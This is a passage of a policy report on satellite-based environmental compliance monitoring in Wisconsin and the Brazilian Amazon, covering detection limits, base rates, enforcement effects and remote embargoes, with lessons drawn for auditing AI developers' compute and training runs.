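# Lessons from automated environmental compliance monitoring for auditing AI developers

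## How environmental rules are enforced by remote sensing, and what AI auditors want to know

Automated environmental compliance monitoring uses satellites, aircraft, ship transponders and fixed instruments to find likely breaches of environmental law. Much of it is remote sensing, or measurement from a distance. A satellite image can show a forest clearing hundreds of kilometres from the nearest inspector, and an instrument on an aircraft can detect a methane leak that nobody on the ground has noticed. Governments use this data to decide where to send inspectors and, in some cases, whom to punish. Researchers have proposed similar tools for checking on companies that build advanced AI, such as satellite images of the data centres that house AI chips and measurements of their electricity use.

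In the United States, major facilities with permits under the Clean Water Act, the main federal law on water pollution, are due an inspection once every two years and minor ones once every five, but many are never inspected (Chugg, Rothbacher and colleagues, 2022, *Detecting Environmental Violations with Satellite Imagery in Near Real Time*). Between inspections, agencies rely largely on companies' own reports. Remote sensing fills part of that gap. Satellite images provide evidence about a place, so regulators still have to show that a particular person or company broke a rule there.

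### From signal to penalty

The *Compendium of good practices in promoting, monitoring and enforcing environmental compliance*, published in 2022 by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines monitoring as collecting and analysing information on who complies, and enforcement as the response to those who do not. For remote sensing, it is useful to divide the work further into detecting a change, attributing it to a responsible party, confirming that it broke the law, and imposing a sanction. Remote sensing helps a great deal with one of these steps and much less with the others.

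Suppose a law forbids clearing forest without a permit, and a farmer clears twelve hectares without one. Cloud may hide the clearing from satellites until grass has covered the stumps, so nobody detects it. If a satellite records the clearing, the land register may still name an owner who died years ago, so the agency can't attribute the clearing to the farmer. If the agency finds the right farmer, it may be unable to confirm whether the clearing was legal, because it has no inspector to send or keeps its permits on paper in a district office. Even if the agency proves a violation, the farmer may never pay the fine, or a court may strike it down because the agency denied the farmer due process, which means notice, access to the evidence, and a chance to answer it before or soon after the penalty.

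A violation leads to a penalty only if all four steps succeed, so their success rates multiply. If an agency attributes 80% of the clearings it detects, confirms half of those and punishes a quarter of the confirmed cases, it penalizes only one illegal clearing in ten, even if its satellites detect all of them. According to the OECD's economic account, firms weigh the cost of complying against the expected cost of not complying. Better detection raises the expected cost of not complying, but the increase is limited by how often the agency attributes, confirms and punishes the violations it detects.

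Chugg and colleagues built a system that ran into most of these difficulties. Large livestock farms in Wisconsin dispose of manure by spreading it on fields. Manure on frozen ground can run off into streams, so state law largely prohibits spreading it in February and March. The researchers trained image-recognition models to find fresh manure on snow in satellite pictures of 330 farms. After discarding cloudy and unclear pictures, they had about one a week for each farm. They relied on location to link manure to a farm, because hauling manure is expensive and most of it ends up close to the farm that produced it. The list of farms came from an environmental group that had spent months scanning satellite images by hand, because no federal agency keeps accurate records of how many such farms exist and where they are.

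Confirming a violation was harder because Wisconsin allows emergency spreading of liquid manure with the state's approval, so a correctly detected event could be legal. The state agency could not produce a complete list of the approvals it had given. From a random sample of more than 30 spreading events, Chugg and colleagues found public reports by the farm for 13, and only four of those reports mentioned the event. This suggests widespread under-reporting, though the sample is tiny. Volunteers from the Environmental Law and Policy Center visited some suspected sites at the end of the 2021/22 winter, but neither they nor the researchers could impose a penalty.

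Several organisations can share the steps from detection to penalty. Mongabay's *new study provides blueprint to translate satellite data into conservation action* (2018) describes a case from north-eastern Peru. A monitoring group used weekly forest alerts to spot a line of clearing, overlaid other maps to identify a new road as the cause, and sent its findings to more than 2,000 recipients, many of them in government. A Peruvian legal organisation then worked out which laws were at stake. The case was awkward because the responsible party was the regional government, which was paying for the road. In Brazil, the government handles more of the steps itself, issuing forest alerts and using them to impose penalties.

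At the last step, agencies mostly use their mildest tools. Advice, warnings and formal notices are the most common responses in OECD countries, and Finland's authorities issued only 36 compliance notices nationwide over 2015–19. Agencies can also impose fines, suspend or revoke permits and, in the worst cases, seek criminal prosecution. Some countries order operators to fix the problem or pay a fine, and most fix it in time to avoid paying. The sanction determines how much error an agency can tolerate, so an alert that leads to a phone call can be wrong far more often than one that shuts down a business.

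### How far to trust an alert

An alert is an automated signal that a possible violation has occurred at a certain place and time. Its value depends first on the detection limit, the size of the smallest clearing, leak or vessel that a system reliably detects. *Size-dependent validation of MODIS MCD64A1 burned area over six vegetation types* (2017) compares a satellite record of burned land in northern Eurasia with images from another satellite. In one region of deciduous forest, the record contained 2 of 1,431 fires smaller than 100 hectares and 23 of the 139 larger ones. The record was far less complete there than in the other forests studied, but it was generally more likely to miss smaller fires elsewhere too.

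Errors also happen above the detection limit. A false positive is an alert without a violation, and a false negative is a violation that triggers no alert. In Wisconsin, the model classified a hedge as manure. It also flagged real manure on a lagoon, which does not count as spreading on land, and missed vertical streaks in the snow that were manure spreading. Designers can reduce one kind of error by accepting more of the other. Two of the Wisconsin models had almost equal overall scores, but one caught more of the spreading and the other raised fewer false positives. A group with plenty of volunteers to check alerts might reasonably choose the more sensitive model, while an agency with three inspectors might prefer the one with fewer false positives.

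People easily forget the base rate, the share of monitored sites or actors that really are in violation. It enters the calculation like this:

**Share of alerts that are correct = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ [(base rate × detection rate) + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate]**

The detection rate is the share of real violations that trigger an alert. The false-positive rate is the share of compliant sites that trigger one, not the share of alerts that are false. The formula applies Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability given new evidence. *Prevalence threshold (ϕe) and the geometry of screening curves* (2020) derives it for medical screening, where doctors face the same problem with rare diseases.

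Take an invented system that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of compliant sites, and point it at 10,000 sites:

| Base rate | Sites in violation | Correct alerts | False positives | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,800 | 400 | 82% |
| 5% | 500 | 450 | 475 | 49% |
| 1% | 100 | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | about 500 | 2% |

The instrument is identical in every row. At a base rate of 1%, its owner could truthfully advertise it as right about 95% of all sites, and yet some 85 of every 100 sites it flags would be innocent. (A system that never raised an alert would be right about 99% of them.)

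The same arithmetic shows the value of a field check, in which an inspector, a sample or a document confirms the alert. In the 1% row, 15% of the flagged sites are real violators. If a second test with the same error rates were applied only to those sites, about 77% of the sites it flagged would be real violators. This gain depends on the two tests failing for different reasons. A hedge that resembles manure in one satellite image will probably resemble it in the next, but a volunteer at the roadside can see that it is a hedge.

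In the Wisconsin study, the researchers' preferred model scored 0.94 at telling which images contained manure but only 0.63 at picking out separate spreading events, on a standard measure that reflects both kinds of error and where 1 is perfect. They then ran it on images from February and March 2022 and checked samples of the results. Of the detections with the highest confidence scores, 61% were correct, compared with 20% of those with the lowest (repeat detections of the same event counted as errors). Of the sampled images with no detection, 4% contained a spreading event. Weighting each group accordingly, they estimated 951 spreading events across the 330 farms, with a 68% confidence interval from 700 to 1,203. So a system that is too unreliable to prove a violation by any single farm can still give a usable estimate of how common a practice is.

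### Who does the monitoring

A regulator's main advantage is legal power. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can inspect a site, interview staff, take samples, review a company's records and send enforceable written requests for information, according to its *Monitoring Compliance* (2025). It also receives tips from the public and offers incentives to firms that find, disclose and correct their own violations.

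Outside parties such as environmental groups, data companies and neighbours have no such powers, but they can act where the regulator is slow or unwilling. Jones and Patel, analysts at the US nonprofit The Aerospace Corporation, note that Greenpeace uses satellite data as evidence in legal actions, while the French company Kayrros supplies methane alerts to the energy industry. Some outsiders work under contract. Ireland's environmental regulator appoints private firms to monitor air emissions, and Italy lets qualified auditing firms inspect companies that hold a recognised environmental certificate.

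The monitored firm knows its own site best, but it also has the most to lose from a bad reading. Regulators still rely on it heavily because it is cheap and already there. *Remote Sensing-Based Monitoring Networks* (Quigley, 2024) criticises US methane policy for this reliance. Official totals for the oil and gas industry add up the companies' own engineering calculations, and one study found that US fields emitted roughly three times the government's figure. Such a gap can arise without anyone lying, because a calculation that assumes working equipment leaves out emissions from broken valves.

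### What an auditor of an AI developer would want to know

AI developers also supply much of the evidence about their own conduct. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders are right to distrust companies that assess themselves, and proposes audits by independent experts with deep access to non-public information. These auditors would be independent outsiders, but they would see inside the company in a way that environmental groups using satellites cannot. Their work would combine verification (confirming whether a specific claim is true) with evaluation (measuring the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them).

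An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which developers set by having computers adjust them repeatedly against examples. A training run is the period of computing in which a developer produces a model or trains it further. Training runs use AI chips, which are processors that do huge amounts of simple arithmetic in parallel. Developers keep the chips in data centres, large buildings with the power and cooling that thousands of chips need. Compute is the processing that the chips do, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as one multiplication.

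The most powerful AI systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, according to *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024). A single chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need more than 300 years to do this much computation, so developers run thousands of chips together.

An auditor would want to know where the chips are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits this task into accounting for how known data centres are used and making sure that no one has hidden ones. Locating a data centre is not enough, because a training run inside a legal data centre can still break the rules, much as a Wisconsin farm with a valid permit can spread its manure in the wrong month.

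The auditor would also want to know how much compute a training run used, since some rules apply only above a set number of FLOP. The developer will normally supply that figure, so the auditor needs a way to check it. Even an honest figure can differ from the chips' recorded activity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a developer that declares a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, because they repeated many calculations to save memory. The auditor would find a 50% discrepancy even though the developer hadn't lied, so this kind of mismatch needs the same follow-up as an alert about a cleared field.

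Finally, the auditor would want to know how the resulting model behaves, such as whether it helps users carry out cyberattacks or permanently deletes files it should have left alone. Brundage and colleagues define the most advanced systems by their capabilities rather than their compute, arguing that capabilities bear more directly on risk. A model can also become more dangerous after the company relaxes a filter or connects a new tool, and the company may use versions internally that the public never sees.

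Compute is the most physical of these, so it is natural to compare it with forests and smokestacks. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists the properties that make it useful for regulating AI. Large-scale training is detectable because it often needs thousands of specialised chips in a large, power-hungry data centre. Governments can restrict access to chips far more easily than access to data, algorithms or trained models. People can also count chips and operations, although the example of the repeated calculations suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

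Baker and colleagues looked for checks that would work even against a state determined to conceal a violation, and they list satellite images only as a supplement. Their main methods rely on security features inside AI chips, monitoring devices attached to the chips, and people, through whistleblowing, interviews and intelligence work.

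## Satellite alerts against Amazon deforestation

In 2004 Brazil's federal government launched a plan against Amazon deforestation, centred on satellite alerts. The Amazon lost more than 27,000 square kilometres of forest that year, an area about the size of Albania. *Deforestation Scale and Farm Size* (Assunção, Gandour and colleagues, 2015) reports that the annual loss had fallen to about 4,500 square kilometres by 2012. But the plan also expanded protected areas, the government later tied farm credit to environmental compliance, and crop prices rose and fell over the same period. The drop is therefore weak evidence that the alerts themselves reduced deforestation, and economists have had to look for better comparisons. They have also found that landholders kept clearing patches too small to trigger an alert.

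### From image to inspector

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research, INPE, runs the alert system, known as DETER from its Portuguese name. The original version used MODIS, an instrument aboard the Terra satellite that covers the whole Brazilian Amazon daily. *DETERring Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2019) explains that the system sorted the land in each image into areas with and without vegetation, then compared images of the same place from two dates. If vegetation had disappeared between those dates, INPE issued an alert with the coordinates. Ibama, the federal environmental agency, used the alerts to decide where to send officers, who imposed penalties if they found evidence of illegal clearing.

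Before DETER, Ibama relied on its own intelligence and on anonymous calls to a hotline. It could send up helicopters, but they had a short range and put officers in danger. DETER gave it a new map of alerts every two weeks, and every weekday from 2011. Mullan, West and colleagues count more than 70,000 alerts between 2004 and 2017 in *Estimating the Value of Near-real-time Satellite Information for Monitoring Deforestation*. The alerts covered about 88,000 square kilometres, an average of about 125 hectares each.

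INPE also runs PRODES, an annual survey that dates from 1988 and supplies the official deforestation figure. PRODES uses more detailed images and only the clearest from the dry season, so clouds hide much less of the forest. Its year runs from August to July. It counts only places that have lost all or nearly all their trees, which leaves out forest that loggers have thinned. Once INPE has mapped a place as cleared, PRODES never counts it again, even if the forest grows back and someone clears it again.

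| | DETER (original version) | PRODES |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Directing inspectors | Measuring annual forest loss |
| Width of a pixel | 250 metres | 20–30 metres |
| Images used | Daily, all year | The best from each dry season |
| Smallest clearing recorded | 25 hectares | 6.25 hectares |

### Why speed mattered

Brazil had PRODES maps for sixteen years before it had DETER, and deforestation stayed high for the first ten of those years. Mullan and colleagues attribute this partly to the long delay before the information reached the enforcement agencies.

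An officer who arrived a year late still had some chance of finding the person responsible. Most people who clear Amazon forest want to farm the land or claim it as their own, so they tend to stay. Pasture covers 63% of the cleared area and crops another 6%. Uncertain land titles, however, made it difficult to find the person responsible.

Ibama issued a fine for almost every violation its officers found, but it collected few of those fines. Its most effective penalty was to seize or destroy the equipment on the site, because tractors are expensive. Owners rarely leave tractors behind once the work is done, so officers had to arrive while the clearing was still going on. Faster detection therefore improved the last of the four steps from signal to penalty as well as the first.

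Violations were easier to confirm in the Amazon than in Wisconsin, where farmers could have permission to spread manure in winter. Landowners in the Brazilian Amazon need authorisation to clear forest and may clear at most 20% of a property. All clearing is illegal on public land that the government has not assigned to any use. Officials told Assunção and colleagues informally that more than 90% of Amazon clearing over the previous two decades had been illegal. This figure is an educated guess, because the deforestation data do not separate legal from illegal clearing. If it is right, an alert showing only missing trees probably marked an offence.

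### Clouds as a natural experiment

The effect of enforcement is hard to measure because inspectors go where people are clearing forest. A municipality (Brazil's unit of local government) with many fines will tend to have a lot of deforestation, even if every fine prevents some, so a direct comparison can make enforcement look useless. When Assunção and colleagues compared fines directly with the next year's clearing, they found practically no relationship.

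Economists have used cloud cover to estimate how enforcement affects deforestation. MODIS cannot record the ground beneath a cloud, so a municipality with a cloudy year gets fewer alerts and fewer visits from Ibama, regardless of how much forest is being cleared. If clearing then increases, weaker enforcement is a likely cause. Economists call cloud cover an instrument here because it changes the supposed cause (enforcement) without otherwise affecting the outcome (deforestation).

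The researchers applied the idea to 521 municipalities, nearly all of those in the Amazon biome, from 2006 to 2016. They had no record of where Ibama had sent its officers, so they used the number of deforestation fines as a stand-in. They first checked that clouds hindered enforcement, and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a municipality's cloud cover reduced the number of fines by nearly 25% of the average. They then compared only the variation in fines that came from clouds with the forest loss that PRODES recorded a year later. They allowed a year because people need time to notice changes in Ibama's activity.

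Each additional fine reduced the next year's clearing by about 7%. The average municipality had 9.87 fines a year, so halving enforcement would remove about five of them:

**Increase in clearing = e^(0.0743 × 9.87 ÷ 2) − 1 ≈ 0.44, or 44%**

Here 0.0743 is the estimated effect of one fine on the logarithm of the cleared area. The example was topical because the government's original 2020 budget proposed cutting funding for environmental monitoring and enforcement by up to half. The 44% comes from the 2019 working paper. The journal version, *DETER-ing Deforestation in the Amazon* (Assunção, Gandour and Rocha, 2023), uses the same method and also concludes that monitoring and enforcement curb deforestation.

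The result depends on clouds affecting clearing only by keeping inspectors away. Rain could make this assumption false, because cloudy years tend to be wet and wet weather may change how much forest people clear. The researchers adjusted for rainfall and temperature, and for the clouds in PRODES's own images, which could hide forest loss from the survey. They also compared each municipality with itself over time, so that lasting differences such as soil quality would not matter. The result held when they used other weather records, allowed for protected areas, and looked only at the more heavily forested municipalities. The Amazon has few weather stations, though, so any adjustment for rain is approximate.

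Assunção and colleagues think it unlikely that landowners deliberately used clouds to hide clearing, even though INPE publishes maps of cloud cover. Cloud cover varies a lot within a year, clearing takes time, and the bare ground is still there when the sky clears. Clouds could still weaken enforcement, because the tractor may be gone by then.

More fines in one municipality were also associated with less deforestation in the surrounding ones, so the clearing did not simply move next door. This held whether the researchers counted the municipalities that shared a border, the three nearest, or all those within 100 kilometres. DETER covered the whole region at once, so a landowner had little reason to think the next municipality safer.

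The study cannot show why enforcement worked. Fines and raids may have deterred people by convincing them that Ibama would catch them, or Ibama may have taken so many machines that their owners could not clear as much the next year. Destroying a tractor can have both effects, and the data do not separate them. Anyone who wants to copy the system would need to know which mattered more. If it was deterrence, reliable alerts with moderate penalties might be enough elsewhere, but if it was the loss of machinery, alerts would achieve little without officers on the ground.

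The method also measures the combined effect of alerts and enforcement. To estimate DETER's share of that effect, the researchers simulated how much forest the municipalities would have lost if Ibama had kept issuing fines at its 2002–04 rate. The simulated loss over the period was 279,000 square kilometres. With no enforcement at all, it was 338,000, almost five times the actual loss.

These totals are less reliable than the 44%. A loss of 279,000 square kilometres over eleven years averages about 25,000 a year, close to the 2004 peak, which would mean that little else reduced deforestation. But in an earlier study cited by Mullan and colleagues, Assunção, Gandour and another economist attributed nearly half of the deforestation avoided in 2005–09 to less favourable conditions for farming. The simulation extrapolates from an effect that the researchers estimated using ordinary variation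 in cloud cover to a situation that nobody observed.

Using a different method, Mullan and colleagues estimate that DETER prevented between 467,000 and 471,000 square kilometres of deforestation from 2001 to 2015, more than twice what the Amazon actually lost. The simulation by Assunção and colleagues implies roughly 210,000 for 2006–16. Mullan and colleagues explain that DETER's effect is hard to estimate because it started everywhere at the same time, leaving no part of the Brazilian Amazon as a comparison, and because several other policies of the period also used satellite data. Their narrow range does not reflect most of this uncertainty.

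The programme was cheap enough to be worthwhile even if it saved much less forest than estimated. Ibama and INPE together cost about $685 million a year, including their work unrelated to the Amazon. Assunção and colleagues calculate that enforcement paid for itself if avoiding a tonne of carbon dioxide was worth at least $0.69. Even if they overstated the forest saved tenfold, the break-even price would be about $7, when many carbon-pricing schemes charged more than $10. They also found no loss of farm output in places with more enforcement, although their figures leave out informal farming.

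### Clearings under 25 hectares

DETER's original detection limit was 25 hectares, or four MODIS pixels of 6.25 hectares each. Inspectors were much less likely to visit smaller clearings. These clearings' share of the total cleared area rose from under a quarter in 2002 to more than half by the early 2010s.

Landowners may have learned to stay below the limit, but the share of small clearings could also have doubled just because large ones became rarer. Total deforestation had fallen by more than 80% since 2004. The change might also reflect who was clearing the forest. Big ranchers may have stopped while small farmers, who had always cleared a few hectares at a time, carried on as before.

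Assunção and colleagues tried to tell these explanations apart in their 2015 study of farm sizes. They matched PRODES maps with the registered boundaries of about 71,000 properties in Mato Grosso and Pará, the two states that accounted for most of the deforestation. If large landowners had switched to smaller patches, large properties should have kept their share of the total. If small farmers had become the main source of clearing, the share of small properties should have risen. ("Small" is relative here. The legal definition varies by municipality, but on average it takes in properties of up to about 350 hectares in Mato Grosso and 280 in Pará.)

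| | Mato Grosso | Pará |
|---|---|---|
| Large properties' share of clearing, 2002 to 2012 | About 70% throughout | From 60% to about 40% |
| Small properties' share of clearing, 2002 to 2012 | Under 10% throughout | From 15% to about 40% |
| Fall in clearing on small properties, 2002 to 2012 | More than 90% | 69% |
| Share of small properties' clearing in patches under 25 hectares, 2002 | Under 25% | Over 60% |

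The two states fit different explanations. In Mato Grosso, large properties still did most of the clearing, but in smaller pieces, and the change began around the time DETER started. Assunção and colleagues call deliberate evasion a plausible explanation. In Pará, small farmers came to do a larger share of the clearing. Most of their clearings had been under 25 hectares before DETER existed, so they could escape it without changing anything. Small clearings had also been making up a growing share of Pará's deforestation in the early 2000s, partly before any alert system existed. Some larger landowners in the state may have adapted as well.

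This is reasonable evidence of adaptation in Mato Grosso, but not proof. The maps show only where and how much forest people cleared, and landowners could have had other reasons for clearing it in smaller pieces. The sample is also incomplete, because registration was not yet compulsory and the registered properties covered less than half of the unprotected land in each state. By 2012 less than a quarter of the clearing took place on registered properties, down from about half in the early 2000s. People who intended to clear forest had good reason not to register, because registering gave the state a map of their property.

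*Pervasive Rise of Small-scale Deforestation in Amazonia* (Kalamandeen, Gloor and Mitchard, 2018) covers the whole Amazon, including the parts outside Brazil, and uses counts of clearings, which avoids the problem with shares. Between 2001–07 and 2008–14, the number of new clearings larger than 50 hectares fell by 46%, while the number smaller than one hectare rose by 34%. But someone trying to avoid a 25-hectare limit would not need to keep clearings below one hectare. Deforestation was also moving from the southern Brazilian Amazon towards Peru and Bolivia, where Ibama has no officers. A growing number of small farmers would explain these figures at least as well as evasion by large ones.

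### Judging a policy by the regulator's own data

Small clearings also make it harder to tell whether a policy has worked. In 2008 the government blacklisted 36 municipalities with severe deforestation, and the list soon grew to 43. Landowners there faced closer surveillance, tighter limits on clearing permits and less access to farm credit. A municipality could get off the list by showing that its deforestation had fallen substantially. Mullan and colleagues cite one estimate that the blacklist reduced forest loss in 2008–12 by between 13% and 36%.

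*Beyond the Canopy*, a conference paper by Baragwanath and Shinde (2025), finds that such estimates are too favourable. They compared several satellite datasets, using more than 180 billion Landsat pixels. The dataset that officials and researchers have traditionally used to enforce and evaluate the policy misses small clearings and systematically overstates the blacklist's success. They also find that people responded to stricter monitoring by clearing smaller patches, which the coarser data did not pick up.

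Missing small clearings causes this error only if landowners respond to the monitoring by moving more of their clearing into small patches. Take a hypothetical municipality that loses 100 square kilometres of forest in a year, of which 10 are in patches too small for the regulator's data. The regulator records 90. After the policy, the municipality loses 60. If a tenth of the loss is still in small patches, the regulator records 54 and correctly reports a fall of 40%. But if small patches now account for 24 of the 60, the regulator records 36 and reports a fall of 60%. The regulator overstates the fall more as landowners shift more of their clearing into small patches.

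This problem affects the cloud study less, because it measured deforestation with PRODES, whose minimum clearing size was a quarter of DETER's. If a landowner switched from 50-hectare clearings to 20-hectare ones, PRODES still recorded them. If he switched to five-hectare clearings, PRODES missed them, and the study counted the lost forest as saved by enforcement. Some of the 44% could therefore be clearing that became visible to PRODES when enforcement weakened and people stopped keeping it small.

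The same thing could happen with AI rules that apply only above a set number of FLOP. If developers split their training into smaller runs, a regulator that counted only the large ones would see its figures improve.

### The alerts of 2025–26

INPE has since moved DETER to finer images, which reveal smaller clearings. The current series of alerts starts in 2016 (Brasil de Fato, *Com menor nível de alertas de desmatamento na Amazônia, ambientalistas defendem fiscalização*, 2026), so recent totals are not directly comparable with those of the original system. Lowering the detection limit exposes landowners who had kept their clearings below the old one, though they can respond by making their clearings smaller still.

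Between August 2025 and July 2026, DETER issued alerts for 2,874 square kilometres of the Amazon, the smallest area in the series. The area for the previous twelve months was 4,495 square kilometres (Brandão, 2026, *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*). The area under alert fell by 49% in Mato Grosso and 25.5% in Pará but rose by 32.5% in Roraima.

PRODES produced similar results in October. It put the year's loss at 3,335 square kilometres, the lowest since the survey began in 1988, according to ABC News' *Brazil says Amazon deforestation fell to the lowest level since 1988* (2026). INPE's *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica* puts the fall from the previous year at 41.8%. The loss figure is still an estimate, according to Neves's *Desmatamento cai ao menor nível desde 1988 na Amazônia e no Cerrado* (2026). It also excludes areas that fire, logging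 and drought have damaged without clearing the forest completely. Such damage affects about 40% of the Amazon and has spread faster than clear-cutting in recent years.

The government has an interest in these numbers. The United States had cited Brazilian deforestation as a reason for extra tariffs, and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva said in August that Brazil would now include INPE's data in every letter it sent to Washington. This makes an independent count useful. Imazon, a Brazilian research organisation, runs its own satellite alerts and found 2,702 square kilometres of deforestation over the same twelve months, according to Sputnik Brasil's *Terras indígenas alcançam desmatamento zero em 60% dos territórios da Amazônia* (2026). That total is close to DETER's, but Imazon recorded a much smaller fall, of 23%.

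The last few years have also shown that alerts achieve little if nobody acts on them. Under President Jair Bolsonaro, from 2019 to 2022, DETER kept running, but the government shelved the 2004 plan and stopped imposing sanctions for clearing detected by satellite. Deforestation rose by about 60%, ABC News reports. Lula revived the plan and the sanctions in 2023, and the government says that deforestation has fallen by 71% since then. Too much changed at once to isolate the effect of any single policy, but these swings are hard to explain if monitoring alone is enough to deter people. The sanctions also face political opposition, and in May 2026 Mongabay reported that Congress had passed a bill to bar use of the satellite tool.

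## Penalties based on satellite images alone in Brazil

Ibama issues remote embargoes, which bar commercial use of cleared land, from satellite images without a site visit. The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress, approved a bill on these embargoes on 20 May 2026 and sent it to the Senate, but Congress has not passed it. Farm groups are also fighting a rule that would make banks consult PRODES before granting subsidised loans. Both disputes are mainly about whether landowners should be able to defend themselves before they lose money or only afterwards.

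### From image to embargo

Ibama has issued embargoes this way since 2016. When a satellite image shows a recent clearing, officers check whether an environmental licence covers it. If they find none, they embargo the land without visiting it, as a precaution against further damage. The owner then can't get a bank loan for the area, and slaughterhouses and grain traders may stop buying from it. The owner can appeal, but only after the embargo has taken effect.

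Wallace Lopes, who represents the federal environmental agents' association, told Mongabay that offenders usually pay less than 5% of the value of their fines, and often nothing, because cases expire after repeated appeals. An embargo, however, costs money from the first day, which makes it one of Ibama's most effective measures but also makes a mistaken embargo more harmful than a mistaken fine.

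Jair Schmitt, Ibama's director of environmental protection, says that the agency issues about 4,000 embargoes a year in the Amazon, covering some 500,000 hectares, and that it issues about half of them remotely. An officer in the field issues two a day on average, at a cost of about 50 reais ($10) per hectare, while an officer at a desk can issue up to ten, at 3.54 reais per hectare. The figure of 4,000 may be high, since Mongabay also reports 3,520 embargoes for deforestation nationwide between January and September 2025, 60% of them in the Amazon, a rate of about 2,800 a year there.

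Remote embargoes save little money. If they cover half of the 500,000 hectares, issuing them in the field instead would cost an extra 11.6 million reais (about $2.3 million) a year, a tiny fraction of what Ibama and INPE spend. Inspectors are scarcer than money. Mongabay reports 750 of them in one article and about 1,250 in another, and either number is too few to visit more than a fraction of the clearings soon after they appear.

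Supporters of remote embargoes plausibly credit them with much of the fall in deforestation since 2023, but the cloud study can't confirm this. Its data end in 2016, the year remote embargoes began, and it measured enforcement by officers who could seize or burn a tractor on the spot. A remote embargo puts pressure on the owner only through banks and buyers, so it should worry a rancher with a loan and a contract with a large slaughterhouse more than one who has neither.

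### A rule for banks

An embargo blocks credit only on land that Ibama has already acted against. *Crédito rural financiou R$ 92,4 bi em áreas com alertas ambientais* (Cardoso, 2026) reports an estimate by MapBiomas, a Brazilian land-mapping network, that about 15% of public rural credit between 2019 and 2025, or 92.4 billion reais, went to properties with alerts for deforestation or damaged vegetation. Some of that clearing may have been legal.

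In December 2024 the National Monetary Council (CMN), made up of the finance and planning ministers and the president of the central bank, ruled that before granting rural credit, banks must check whether PRODES has recorded any loss of native vegetation on the property after 31 July 2019. The same resolution barred subsidised loans for projects that involve clearing. The Climate Policy Initiative, a research organisation, points out that such a ban is weak on its own because a farmer could spend the loan on seed and their own savings on clearing. The PRODES check is harder to get round because it covers the whole property.

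The council has postponed the check twice. The check began on 1 April 2026 for properties larger than four fiscal modules (a module is a unit of land area that varies by municipality, and the law generally treats farms of up to four modules as small). About six weeks later, the CMN (2026) moved the start to 2027.

| Date of decision | Start for larger properties | Start for the smallest properties |
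|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 2 January 2026 | 2 January 2026 |
| December 2025 | 1 April 2026 (over four modules) | 4 January 2027 |
| May 2026 | 4 January 2027 (over fifteen modules), then 1 July 2027 for the next size class | January 2028 |

Banks therefore do not have to make the check at present. *Adiamento de nova regra do crédito rural beneficia propriedades desmatadas no MT* (Dallabrida Wisentainer, 2026) describes farms in Mato Grosso that received subsidised credit but that banks might have turned down if the rule had started on time.

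The government had a reasonable case for starting with large farms. Ministério da Fazenda's *Voto 82/2025–CMN* (2025), the finance ministry's proposal for the first postponement, cites a study that matched PRODES maps with property boundaries. Small properties made up 85% of those that stood to lose credit but only 33% of the cleared area. Starting with the large ones could therefore cover two-thirds of the clearing while checking 15% of the properties. That reasoning doesn't explain the second postponement, which also exempted large farms.

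### Misread images and legal clearings

The environment ministry (MMA) compiles the list that banks consult. According to its *Nota Explicativa da Metodologia*, the ministry lays the PRODES clearings over the boundaries in the national rural property register and adds up the area cleared on each property since the cut-off date. A property goes on the list if the total exceeds 6.25 hectares in the Amazon, 5 in the Cerrado savanna and the Pantanal wetlands, or 2 in Brazil's other biomes. Because the limit applies to the total, a farmer can't avoid the list by clearing a few hectares every year, provided that PRODES records each patch. The ministry leaves out land-reform settlements and the territories of traditional communities.

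A flag can be wrong because someone has misread the image. In *Restrição de Operações de Crédito Rural por Incidência de indício de desmatamento*, Goulart, Rios and Ananias (2026) say farmers have reported being flagged after removing an old orchard, preparing fallow land for planting, or replacing eucalyptus with coffee. All three work for the Confederation of Agriculture and Livestock (CNA), the main farm lobby, which is campaigning against the rule. In each case, the vegetation that disappeared was a crop or regrowth, not native forest. Better images and trained interpreters could prevent many such errors.

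Better images would not help a farmer who had permission to clear. The ministry warns in its note that a match between a clearing and a property does not mean the clearing should be presumed illegal. Ibama looks for a licence before it issues an embargo, but the banks' list includes both legal and illegal clearings, and the farmer has to produce the permit. If officials are right that about 90% of Amazon clearing is illegal, roughly one flag in ten there would be for a legal clearing even if every image were read perfectly. That share is probably higher in the Cerrado, where the law lets most owners clear much more of their land.

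The government could reduce this problem by checking for permits before it publishes the list, but its records are incomplete. The study behind the finance ministry's proposal searched Ibama's databases for permits, and the ministry concedes that these don't include all the authorisations that state agencies issue. It adds that the data can't show whether all the clearings were legal. Ibama can make the same error with remote embargoes when its officers can't see a valid state permit. Wisconsin's regulator had a similar gap in its records of approved manure spreading, but nobody there lost a loan because of it.

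The wrong farm can also be flagged, because owners declare their own boundaries in the property register. The CNA says the authorities have analysed and validated only 7.2% of the entries. If two neighbours claim the same strip of land and one of them clears it, both may be listed. The minimum areas give some protection, since an overlap of a few hectares in the Amazon isn't enough to trigger a flag.

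Neither the government nor the farm lobby has supported its case with a measured error rate for these flags. The CNA's examples show that mistakes happen but not how often. The best available judgement may come from André Nassar, head of Abiove, the association of Brazil's soybean processors. In *Paradoxo do Prodes, eficiência no monitoramento, lentidão na regularização*, Nassar (2026) writes that in his experience false positives are exceptions in the Amazon, whereas producers' groups say they recur in the Cerrado. Abiove's members buy from these farmers and have used PRODES for years, so he is well placed to know, but his view is still an impression. Inspectors could measure the rate by visiting a random sample of a few hundred flagged properties in each biome and checking their permits.

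### How a farmer contests a flag

A farmer can look up the property on INPE's public map before applying for a loan. If PRODES shows a clearing, the right response depends on what happened:

- If the clearing was legal, the farmer gives the bank the permit.
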